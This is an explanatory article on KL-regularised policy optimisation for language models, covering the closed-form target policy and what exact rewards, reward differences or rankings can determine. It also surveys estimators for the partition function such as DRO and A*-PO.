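# Policy optimisation from exact reward values, reward differences or rankings

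## The learning problem and three kinds of reward information

Policy optimisation is the part of machine learning that improves a policy, a rule for making choices that gives each option a probability. A reward function gives each option a number that measures how good it is, and a learning algorithm shifts the probabilities towards options with higher rewards. Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries options, receives a signal about their rewards and adjusts its policy.

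The learning signal can be the reward itself, the difference between two rewards, or a ranking. A programmer can run generated code against a set of tests and report the exact share that it passes. Someone who reads two answers to a question may know how much better the second is without being able to score either one alone, and a reader in more of a hurry may say only which she prefers. The form of the signal limits which optimisation methods a developer can use. It also affects how much data those methods need and, even with unlimited data, which policy they arrive at.

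Fine-tuning language models is a convenient setting for studying this because its standard objective has an exact solution. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text. A prompt, x, is the text a user supplies, and a response, y, is the whole text the model returns. The model writes its response a piece at a time, but the full response can be treated mathematically as a single choice. A language model is then a policy that gives every possible response to each prompt a probability, π(y|x). The model before fine-tuning is the reference policy, with probabilities ref(y|x), and r(x,y) is the reward of response y to prompt x.

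### The penalised objective and its solution

The expected reward is the average reward of the responses that the policy produces. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why maximising it alone ruins a language model. If one response has the highest reward, the best policy gives it probability one and never writes anything else. They cite signs of this collapse, such as repetition and lost fluency, in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Better exploration would not prevent this, and neither would a perfect reward function, since any probability given to the second-best response lowers the average. They grant that a user who wants a summary may care only about the single best one, but even then a spread of probabilities shows how uncertain the model is.

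Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ ref) = sum over y of π(y|x) × log[ π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ]

It is zero when the two policies agree on every response and positive otherwise. The KL-regularised objective, averaged over prompts, is

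expected reward − beta × KL(π ‖ ref)

where beta sets the weight of the penalty. A small beta lets the reward dominate, and a large one holds the policy close to its starting point. Korbak and colleagues trace the objective to work from 2017 on what its developers called conservative fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a further reason for the penalty: where the reward comes from a learned model, that model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that strays far enough will find responses that the model scores wrongly.

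The best policy for this objective has a formula. Rafailov and colleagues derive it in an appendix, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, goes through the algebra line by line. Suppose that the policy is free to take any probabilities at all on each prompt, so that each prompt is a separate problem. For one prompt the objective is

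sum over y of π(y|x) × { r(x,y) − beta × log[ π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ] }

Dividing by −beta turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

sum over y of π(y|x) × { log[ π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ] − r(x,y)/beta }

The reward term r/beta equals log exp(r/beta), so it can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies ref(y|x) in the denominator. The braces then hold the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/beta). This looks almost like another KL divergence. The obstacle is that the products ref × exp(r/beta) do not add up to one, and so do not form a policy. Their total is the partition function:

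Z(x) = sum over y of ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/beta)

Dividing each product by Z(x) gives a proper set of probabilities, the target policy:

target(y|x) = ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/beta) / Z(x)

In terms of the target, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ target) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is never negative and is zero only when π equals the target (Gibbs' inequality). The target is therefore the unique best policy, and its objective value is beta × log Z(x). Any other policy has an objective value lower by beta × KL(π ‖ target).

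Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior, the factor exp(r/beta) as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. A response that has probability zero under the reference policy therefore also has probability zero under the target, however high its reward.

The formula is standard in this literature, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives it in the same form. It describes an ideal policy that a real network may be unable to match. A real network shares its weights across all prompts, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the target may lie outside the set of policies the network can represent. For a language model, the target also can't be computed directly, because the sum in Z(x) runs over every possible text. The target policy is what a method would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimisation,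 so it is the right thing to compare when asking what a signal allows in principle.

### A worked example

In a simple example, one prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and beta is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
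| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 4.02 | 0.75 |

The fourth column adds up to Z, about 5.33, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The probabilities there add up to 0.99 because of rounding. Response C, the least likely at the start, now has three quarters of the probability.

The target policy has the highest objective any policy can reach, and comparing it with two other policies illustrates this. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.9 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.9. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 3 and a penalty of log 5, about 1.61, so its objective is 1.39. The target has an expected reward of 2.41 and a penalty of 0.74, so its objective is 1.67, which is log 5.33, matching the derivation. With beta at 10, the target would be about 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, barely different from the reference policy.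 With beta at 0.5, C would have 97% of the probability.

The formula also gives the ratio between any two responses without reference to Z:

target(C) / target(A) = [ ref(C) / ref(A) ] × exp( [r(C) − r(A)] / beta )

Here that is 0.4 × exp(3), or about 8. The target policy depends on the rewards only through such differences, including how large they are.

### What each kind of information leaves open

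A source of data can be defined by the changes to the reward function that would leave the data unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) builds a general theory on this idea. If two reward functions produce the same data, no learner can tell them apart, even with an unlimited amount of it. This ambiguity matters only if the two reward functions lead to different policies. Exact reward values, reward differences and rankings differ in which reward functions they can distinguish.

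**Exact values.** The learner sees r(x,y) for each response that it tries. With unlimited data, it can determine the reward function completely, because a change to any response's reward would change a value that it sees. A common example is the pass rate of a test suite. A program that passes 7 of 10 tests has a reward of 0.7, which can be calculated without comparing it with another program. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses this reward for programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The values are exact only with respect to the chosen reward. A pass rate doesn't measure whether the code is readable, and if readability matters, the problem is the choice of reward rather than the information about it.

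**Reward differences.** The learner sees how much better one response is than another to the same prompt, on a scale that all prompts share. It cannot detect a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards, even if the constant differs between prompts, so r(x,y) and r(x,y) + b(x) produce the same data for any function b. In the example, the learner would see that B beats A by 1 and C beats B by 2, just as it would if the rewards were 10, 11 and 13.

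They would also give the same target policy. Adding 10 to every reward multiplies each entry in the fourth column of the table by exp(10), about 22,000, and multiplies Z by the same factor, which cancels when each entry is divided by Z. A learner that sees only reward differences cannot detect such a constant shift, but it does not need to for this objective.

A stated strength of preference is a signal of this kind. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, and gathered figures for more than 25,000 pairs. If a person's satisfaction rises in proportion to money, as they explicitly assume, the payment equals the reward difference. In one pair, a question about common data structures receives a full list from one response and a spreadsheet error message from the other,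 and the recorded value is 6.34. In another, both responses accurately explain the term "nuclear family", but one is a little more formal and informative, and the value is 0.13. If the labellers had only picked winners, the two pairs would have produced the same record.

With **rankings only**, the learner sees the order of the responses to a prompt but not the gaps between their rewards. Applying a strictly increasing function to the rewards keeps the order the same, so the learner cannot detect it, even if the function differs between prompts. A choice between two answers shows which has the higher reward. People do not always repeat their choices, and under the Bradley–Terry model, how often they choose each answer depends on the size of the reward difference, so their inconsistency can carry information about the gaps. A ranking in the strict sense gives only the settled order, without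 these frequencies.

Here, the information hidden from the learner affects the target policy. If the reward of C drops from 3 to 1.2 and the others stay at 0 and 1, the order from worst to best is still A, B, C, so the learner's data is unchanged. But the products of reference probability and exp(reward) are now 0.50, 0.82 and 0.66, and the target policy becomes about 0.25, 0.41 and 0.34. B has replaced C as the most probable response, although C still has the higher reward.

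The reference policy favours B over C by 0.3 to 0.2, a factor of 1.5. By the ratio formula, when beta is 1, C needs a reward lead of more than log 1.5, about 0.41, to overtake B. A lead of 2 is enough, but a lead of 0.2 is too small. A ranking shows that the lead is positive but not whether it exceeds 0.41, so it can't determine which of the two the new policy favours.

A learner can subtract exact reward values to get differences, and the sign of each difference gives the order. Recovering differences from an order, or exact values from differences, requires an added assumption. Although written as numbers, ratings from one to five give only an order unless someone has fixed how much each step is worth. As Whitfill and Slocum observe, a response rated five is not in any clear sense five times as good as one rated one. The step from one to two may also differ in value from the step from four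 to five.

### Information received and information used

Many algorithms discard part of the signal they receive. In a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues treated a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. They had a model write four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, then scored and paired the continuations. Although the exact scores were available, their training method received only which continuation in each pair had scored higher.

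Researchers sometimes discard the distances between rewards deliberately. In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) replaced each numerical reward in a set of control tasks with its rank among the possible rewards, keeping only their order. They did this because the distances are often arbitrary. A designer of a medical system can easily say that a patient's death is worse than a missed cure, but any finite number for the death implies that enough cures would make up for it.

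The method of Matrenok and colleagues takes one response at a time with its numerical reward, as an exact-value method does, but its basic version learns from ranks. Before training, it replaces each reward with the quantile reward, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than the given response. In the example, the quantile rewards of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, whether C's original reward is 3 or 1.2.

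Numerical rewards can also be derived from comparisons. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the choices, and an optimiser trains the policy on the reward model's outputs. The optimiser receives exact values of those outputs, but its information about what people value comes only from their choices and the assumption developers used to turn those choices into numbers. The spacing between the numbers is only as accurate as that assumption.

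## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged

To see which reward functions lead to the same best policy, it helps to leave the KL penalty aside at first and judge a policy by its expected reward alone, added up over prompts:

u(π) = sum over x and y of π(y|x) × r(x,y)

In an appendix, Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions r1 and r2 put all policies in the same order exactly when

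r1(x,y) = a × r2(x,y) + b(x)

Here a is a positive number, the same for every prompt. The shift b(x) may differ between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a term b(x) that depends only on the prompt does not change the order of the policies' totals. The multiplication scales every total by the same positive number, and b(x) adds the same amount to each total because a policy's probabilities for each prompt add up to one.

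The converse uses mixtures of policies. If r1 and r2 order all policies alike, some strictly increasing function f turns each policy's total under r2 into its total under r1. Take two policies with totals s and t under r2, and mix their probabilities with weights λ and 1 − λ. Expected reward is an average, so the mixture's total is the same weighted average of the two original totals, under r1 as well as under r2. Hence

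f(λs + (1 − λ)t) = λf(s) + (1 − λ)f(t)

An increasing function with this property is a straight line, f(t) = at + c, where a > 0. So r1 − a × r2 has the same total, c, for every policy. Shifting some probability from one response to another on a single prompt cannot change this total, so r1 − a × r2 must have the same value for both responses. It therefore depends only on the prompt, so we can write it as b(x).

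Changing the rewards can change which of two policies is better, even if the order of the responses stays the same. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have the same order whether their rewards are 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 1 and 1.2. A policy that always answers B averages 1 in both cases. A policy that mixes A and C with equal probability averages 1.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so it is better than always answering B only in the first case.

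### The link to expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a similar result about gambles in the 1940s. Suppose someone can compare any two gambles, their preferences have no cycles or sudden jumps, and mixing both gambles with the same third one never reverses their choice. They then choose as if maximising the average of some utility function, and their choices determine that function up to a positive scaling factor and an added constant.

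A policy assigns each prompt a gamble over responses. Whitfill and Slocum adapt a later version of the theory, in which a decision maker does not know the state of the world. Prompts take the place of states, and responses take the place of outcomes. Economists usually assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state, but Whitfill and Slocum drop this assumption because a good answer to one prompt may be useless for another. Without it, the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, but the scale must stay the same, because a preference between whole models also determines how much gain on one prompt makes up for a loss on another.

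With unlimited data, reward differences on a common scale determine the reward function up to a shift b(x) that depends only on x. This shift cancels out of the formula for the target policy, so the differences determine that policy as fully as exact reward values do. The shift also leaves the best policy unchanged when a network can represent only some policies, because adding b(x) changes every policy's objective by the same amount, the average of b, and doesn't affect the KL penalty.

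### Why the scale matters under a penalty

Without a penalty, the value of a has no effect on the best policy. With one, it acts as a change of beta:

a × r − beta × KL = a × [ r − (beta/a) × KL ]

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. With rewards of 0, 2 and 6 and beta at 1, response C gets 97% of the probability, as it did with the original rewards and beta at 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that multiplying the rewards by a constant also generally changes the policy in problems with many steps and a bonus for randomness instead of the penalty.

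An unknown common scale is a fairly mild problem. The rewards still determine the whole family of target policies, one for each beta, and a developer can try several values. A developer can also set a limit on the KL divergence and maximise expected reward within it, in which case the scale doesn't affect which policy is best. Whitfill and Slocum note that this is equivalent to using a penalty. They kept the penalty in their comparison of training methods, so they rescaled people's stated payments to match the spread of Bradley–Terry rewards. Otherwise the same beta would have kept one model closer to its starting point than the other.

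A reward scale that varies between prompts is harder to correct than a constant one. If one prompt's reward differences are four times too large, its effective beta is a quarter of what it should be, and no single choice of beta corrects this for all prompts.

### When a ranking is enough

A ranking determines the best policy if there is no penalty, the learner can optimise each prompt separately, and each response always leads to the same outcome. The best policy then gives every prompt its top-ranked response, regardless of the sizes of the reward differences between responses.

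The table shows what happens to the two reward functions from the example when one of these conditions fails. For the network with shared weights, there is also a second prompt with two responses, which have rewards of 0 and 1 under both functions.

| Situation | Rewards 0, 1, 3 | Rewards 0, 1, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | Always C | Always C |
| Penalty with beta at 1 | C most probable (0.75) | B most probable (0.41) |
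| Shared weights: the network can move the first prompt from B to C, or the second from 0 to 1 | Improve the first prompt (gain of 2 against 1) | Improve the second prompt (gain of 1 against 0.2) |
| Choice between B for certain and an even chance of A or C | Take the chance (1.5 against 1) | Take B (1 against 0.6) |

C always becomes more probable than B if the penalty weight beta is small enough, but how small depends on the difference between their rewards, which a ranking does not show. When C's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, C becomes the more probable response once beta falls below about 0.49.

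A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so improving its answer to one can worsen its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which one model corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100, while a second model slightly improves two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts but is far worse overall. They base a general impossibility theorem on cases like this.

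They also looked for such trade-offs in practice by following 100 validation examples through a training run on pairwise choices. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may be ordinary failures to generalise rather than cases where the network had to do worse on one example to improve on another.

Changing reward values without changing their order can also change the best policy when one choice combines several outcomes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot that earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and either 2 or 3 for the kitchen. The rooms have the same order in both versions. If the robot only has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms, which together earn 2.5, it should clean the other two when the kitchen is worth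 2 and the kitchen when it is worth 3.

**Uncertain outcomes.** A coding model might choose between a cautious patch and a rewrite that could fix everything or break the program. A ranking of the possible results isn't enough to tell whether the rewrite is worth the risk. A ranking of the two options by expected reward would be, but whoever made it would already have had to consider how much the results differ in reward. In the reward-hacking paper, Skalse and colleagues compare staying in the middle of a line with moving left or right at random. Which is better changes when a bell-shaped reward is simplified to a step-shaped one.

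### Right-or-wrong rewards

Many mathematics and programming tasks have only two rewards, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For these tasks, a ranking that records ties gives almost as much information as the values. An increasing function can turn 0 and 1 into any two numbers u and v with v above u, but the new reward is always (v − u) times the old one, plus u. So on a single prompt, every change that keeps the order is a rescaling and a shift. This is not true with three distinct rewards, as the example with A, B and C shows.

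The scale is the same for every prompt because, by convention, a right answer is always worth exactly 1 more than a wrong one. A learner given this convention can turn the order into exact differences. If the reference policy answers a problem correctly 20% of the time and beta is 1, the learner can calculate that the target policy will do so about 40% of the time.

A method that ignores the convention can put rewards for different problems on different scales. For example, the quantile reward of a right answer is 1. If the reference policy is right with probability p, a wrong answer scores 1 − p, so the gap between them is p. The gap is therefore nine times as large for a problem with a 90% success rate as for one with a 10% success rate, although the original gap was 1 for both.

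A ranking also cannot distinguish eight correct answers to a problem from eight wrong ones, since both groups are eight-way ties. Reward differences cannot either, because they are all zero in both cases. Only the exact values separate the two. This does not affect the target policy. If every possible answer ties, the target equals the reference policy whether the answers are right or wrong. If only the sampled answers tie, more samples will eventually include a different result. The distinction can matter in a limited training run, where a developer may want to drop problems the model has already solved and keep the ones it always fails.

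### Problems with many steps

So far, each response has counted as one choice with one reward. In a sequential problem, the learner moves through a series of states, taking an action and collecting a reward at each step. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The return of a trajectory, or complete path through the states, is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

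Adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy when trajectories vary in length, because longer trajectories gain more. Suppose that, without discounting, a robot can reach its charger in two steps for a total reward of 5 or in six steps for a total of 4. Adding 1 to each step's reward changes the totals to 7 and 10, so the six-step route becomes the better one. A bonus for every word of a language model's answer has the same effect. It isn't a shift of the form b(x), because the total bonus depends on the response as well as the prompt. If no trajectory ever ends, a constant c adds c/(1 − γ) to every return and leaves the best policy unchanged.

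Developers often add rewards to guide a learner, which is called reward shaping, but the added rewards can change which policy is best. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a simulated bicycle that receives −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. If each move towards the goal also adds 3, moving forward and then back gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle gets more reward by repeating this for ever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a learner for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

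The solution is to charge for moving away as much as the bonus pays for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each move from s to s′ the amount

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Along a trajectory through states s0, s1, s2 and so on, the additions come to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + …

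Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s0) remains, provided that any state where a trajectory ends has potential zero. Every trajectory from the same starting state therefore loses the same amount. The starting state corresponds to the prompt x, and −Φ(s0) corresponds to b(x). In the bicycle example, setting the potentials along the road to 0, 3, 6 and 9 keeps the bonus of 3 for each move forward but subtracts 3 for each move back, so circling no longer earns a net bonus.

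Shaping can still affect how fast a learner improves. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that certain learners make the same updates with shaping as they would without it if the potentials were added to their initial estimates of each action's value. A good potential therefore lets the learner start with better estimates. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping and positive rescaling may lead to a worse policy.

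### What returns and comparisons leave undetermined

Skalse and colleagues work out how much of the reward function in a sequential decision problem a learner could recover from unlimited data of various kinds. The table leaves out rewards for impossible moves and for moves that no trajectory reaches, which a learner cannot recover from the data.

| What the learner sees | What remains undetermined |
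|---|---|
| Exact return of each whole trajectory | Shaping with potential zero at the starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the single-step rewards and keeps zeros at zero |
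| Preferences between gambles over whole trajectories | The scale, and shaping with the same potential at every starting state |

A learner can infer more about rewards from noisy comparisons than from noiseless ones. The noise here follows the Bradley–Terry model, with returns in place of rewards. To recover a single reward, the learner can compare a one-step fragment with an empty one, whose return is zero. The log-odds that the one-step fragment is preferred are proportional to its reward, whereas a noiseless comparison would show only whether the reward is positive.

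Noiseless comparisons of trajectories can determine the relative sizes of rewards when each trajectory's return is a sum of several rewards. Suppose that one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. Taking the first action twice also earns 1 + γ, so it ties with taking the second once, and that tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. When each trajectory has only one action and one reward, as with a single response to a prompt, there are no sums to compare, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards can't be inferred from their order.

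Exact returns and noisy comparisons are each enough to find an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. Noiseless comparisons are not always enough, because actions in that environment may have uncertain results. The advantage of noise depends on its exact form and on seeing each pair compared many times. Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes of the gaps between returns.

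A change to the reward that leaves the best policy unchanged in one environment may alter it in another. If an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, rewards of 0 for X and 2 for Y have the same average as rewards of 1 for each. Someone inferring the reward from an expert's behaviour in that environment cannot tell the two apart, and does not need to while the probabilities stay the same. But if the action leads to Y nine times out of ten in a new environment, the averages become 1.8 and 1, and the best policy may change. Exact returns avoid this particular ambiguity because they are recorded separately for trajectories through X and trajectories through Y.

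## Learning from exact reward values

Many records of how people use language models contain one response to each prompt and one score for it. For example, a user may click thumbs-up under an answer without seeing another answer to the same question. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) argues that such records are much more abundant than comparisons, which usually come from paid raters. We can train a policy on these records directly if we know the reward above which a response should become more probable. That threshold is beta × log Z(x), and the methods below differ mainly in how they estimate it or avoid needing it.

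### Regression on single responses

Taking the logarithm of the formula for the target policy and rearranging gives

beta × log[ target(y|x) / ref(y|x) ] = r(x,y) − beta × log Z(x)

If the learner knows Z(x), it can calculate the right-hand side for one response on its own. It can then put the policy it is training, π, in place of the target and minimise the average of

{ r(x,y) − beta × log Z(x) − beta × log[ π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ] }²

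This is pointwise regression. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and a beta of 1, log Z is 1.67, so the right-hand side is −1.67 for A, −0.67 for B and 1.33 for C. Training lowers the probabilities of A and B and raises that of C until they are respectively 0.19, 0.51 and 3.77 times their starting values.

A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds the threshold beta × log Z(x). B's reward of 1 is above the reference policy's average of 0.9, but B loses about half its probability because the threshold is 1.67. The threshold always lies between the average reward and the highest one. It is 0.97 when beta is 10 and 2.21 when beta is 0.5, and it approaches the highest reward, 3, as beta goes to zero.

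Matrenok and colleagues saw the effects of a high threshold in their training runs with quantile rewards. With a small beta, most responses sampled from the reference policy fell below the threshold, so training mainly lowered probabilities and did not directly control where the lost probability went. Their best chat results came from a beta of only 0.0003, but they also saw models trained with small betas improve quickly and then degrade sharply.

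The squared error is zero at the target policy regardless of where the responses came from. The learner can therefore reuse old responses, or use ones from people or other models, as long as they cover everything the reference policy could generate. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy according to the rewards of its own samples, work best with samples from the current policy. These are hard to get in large training systems, because the policy has often changed by the time a long response is finished.

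### Why the partition function is hard to estimate

Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, but each term is weighted by its probability under the reference policy. It is therefore an average over the responses that the reference policy writes:

Z(x) = average of exp( r(x,y)/beta ), with y drawn from ref

Only the distribution of rewards matters here, since two responses with the same reward contribute equally. The average of exp(t × r) is the moment generating function of r, and Z(x) is its value at t = 1/beta. In the example, the function is 0.5 + 0.3 × exp(t) + 0.2 × exp(3t), which equals 5.33 at t = 1.

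This suggests estimating Z by drawing responses from the reference policy, scoring them and averaging exp(r/beta). But rare high rewards can dominate the average. With beta at 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's contribution by exp(10), about 22,000. Suppose one response in a million has a reward of 2 and all the others have 0. The rare response adds about 485 to Z, while the rest together add about 1. A sample of a thousand responses will almost certainly not include the rare one, so the estimate of Z will be 1.

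Matrenok and colleagues calculate how bad this gets when rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For an estimate of Z from n samples, the standard deviation divided by the true value is

√[ ( exp(σ²/beta²) − 1 ) / n ]

A usable estimate needs n well above exp(σ²/beta²). With σ at 1 and beta at 0.1, that is exp(100), or about 3 × 10^43 samples for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues give the figure as roughly 10^40, but neither number is feasible. The method would still fail under a less strict standard than variance, because half of Z comes from rewards more than 10 standard deviations above the mean, and the reference policy produces one of those about once in 10^23 draws. The true threshold in this case is 5 points above the mean. Ten samples would typically put it about 1.3 points above the mean, because the estimate is little more than the highest reward in the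 sample.

The figure depends heavily on the ratio of σ to beta. If both are 1, about 170 samples bring the error down to 10%. Rewards with an upper limit are also easier. When answers are simply right or wrong and the reference policy is right with probability p,

Z = 1 − p + p × exp(1/beta)

so the learner only has to estimate p. With p at 0.2 and beta at 0.1 the threshold is 0.84. Eight samples that include at least one right answer give an estimate between 0.79 and 1, which is close enough for many purposes. But about one time in six all eight are wrong, and the estimate is 0.

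One solution is to transform the reward so that its distribution is known in advance, as quantile rewards do. The other methods keep the original reward and replace beta × log Z(x) with a quantity they can compute.

### Learning the threshold

Richemond and colleagues train a second network, V(x), to predict the threshold from the prompt. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), adjusts the policy and V together to minimise the average of

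½ × { r(x,y) − V(x) − beta × log[ π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ] }²

Richemond and colleagues prove that the policy cannot compensate for a wrong value of V, provided the data cover the same responses as the reference policy. If the error is zero everywhere, then π(y|x) = ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/beta) / exp(V(x)/beta). These probabilities must add up to one, so V(x) must equal beta × log Z(x).

Logs with one response per prompt do not meet that condition. On such data, V could equal the reward of each logged response while the policy stayed at the reference, and the error would be zero even though the policy had learned nothing. The method therefore depends on V being unable to memorise the rewards, so that it has to predict a typical reward from what similar prompts have in common.

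An error in V matters more here than in a policy-gradient method. A policy-gradient learner subtracts a baseline from the reward to reduce noise, and an error in that baseline cancels out on average when the responses come from the current policy, but not when they come from another source. Richemond and colleagues bound the error that a wrong V causes in the policy's log-probabilities. The bound is proportional to the error in V divided by beta, so a small beta can magnify the error.

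The researchers tested DRO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses, using T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. PaLM 2, another language model, judged the results and preferred DRO to the starting model in 79% of comparisons at the smaller size and 82% at the larger. Against KTO, an earlier method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, DRO won 63% and 58% of comparisons, respectively. KTO needs yes-or-no labels, so the researchers gave it only whether each reward was above the batch average. DRO received the full score, which may explain some of its advantage. In shorter runs, DRO beat the starting model 77% of the time when V and the policy were separate networks, and 56% when they shared one.

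Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, remove the second network. They estimate Z(x) by adding up the logged responses to the same prompt, y1 to yk:

estimate of Z(x) = sum over j of ref(yj|x) × exp( r(x,yj)/beta )

This estimate has the same form as the exact sum but leaves out every response that isn't in the log. Putting it into the formula for the target therefore gives probabilities that add up to one over the logged responses alone. If the log held only A and B from the example, their target probabilities would be 0.38 and 0.62, leaving nothing for C. With a single logged response, the reward cancels and the target probability is one, however low the reward was.

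In tests on UltraFeedback with Flan-T5 models of up to 2.85 billion parameters, this method won 83% to 85% of comparisons with DRO under one judge model and 65% to 75% under another. Its win rates against the starting model were similar under both judges, which suggests that DRO had hardly improved on the starting model in these runs, although Richemond and colleagues found that it won about 80% of the time. Some of the gains may also come from imitation, which helps whenever the logged responses are better than the model's own. Faye and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on a log with varied, high-quality responses.

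### Estimating the threshold from a batch

If the learner can draw several responses to each prompt, the simplest stand-in for beta × log Z(x) is their average reward. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a language model from 2025, took this approach. They trained in rounds, with the current policy serving as the reference policy for the next round. The average is a good approximation when beta is large. Expanding the logarithm gives

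beta × log Z = mean reward + variance of reward / (2 × beta) + …

and every term after the first shrinks as beta grows. With a small beta the average is far too low. The regression then aims for probabilities that add up to more than one, which no policy can have, and training settles on a compromise.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out what the compromise is. With unlimited samples, the method maximises a different objective:

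expected reward − beta × KL(π ‖ ref) − [ λ / (2 × beta) ] × χ²(π ‖ ref)

The extra penalty, the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (π/ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. It grows quickly when a response's probability rises to many times its old value. The weight λ isn't chosen by anyone. It follows from beta and the rewards, and takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio of new to old probability then satisfies

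log(π/ref) + (λ/beta²) × (π/ref) = (r − mean reward)/beta

In the running example with beta at 1, λ is about 0.36 and the policy is about 0.18, 0.25 and 0.58, whereas the true target is 0.09, 0.15 and 0.75. The bias makes the update smaller, and the effect is largest on hard problems. With right-or-wrong rewards and beta at 0.1, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time has a true target success rate of 99.96%, but subtracting the average gives only about 75%. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the same method reaches 99.7%.

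Xu and colleagues argue that this caution is useful when samples are few. With eight right-or-wrong answers, the average has a standard error of at most 0.18, while the direct estimate of the threshold jumps from 0 to 0.79 when the number of right answers goes from zero to one. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, they report better results and steadier training than with GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that also compares each answer with its group's average.

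The direct estimate can still work if beta is large enough. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use it in a method called A*-PO. Before training they draw eight answers to each problem from the reference policy and compute

V(x) = beta × log[ average of exp( r(x,yi)/beta ) ]

During training, Brantley and colleagues need to sample only one new answer per problem, which they score against the stored estimate of V(x). This estimate is too low on average, because the logarithm of a noisy average tends to fall below the logarithm of the true average. They say this bias shrinks quickly with more samples if the reference policy has a reasonable chance of solving the problem. They also suggest dropping problems for which all the sampled answers are wrong.

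In practice, A*-PO uses a beta of 0.5 to estimate the threshold and 0.001 to train, which changes what the regression does. For a problem solved 20% of the time, the stored threshold is 0.41, but the true threshold at a beta of 0.001 is almost exactly 1. A right answer is then 0.59 above the stored threshold, and to match that, the policy would have to multiply the answer's probability by exp(590). This is impossible, so the error never gets close to zero, and training behaves much like a policy-gradient method that weights each answer by its reward minus 0.41. An inaccurate baseline does little harm because the answers come from the current policy. On a 7-billion-parameter model, A*-PO scored 76.2% on a standard set of competition problems after 11 hours of training, while GRPO scored 73.2% after 20. On two smaller models, the accuracies were about equal and A*-PO was again faster.

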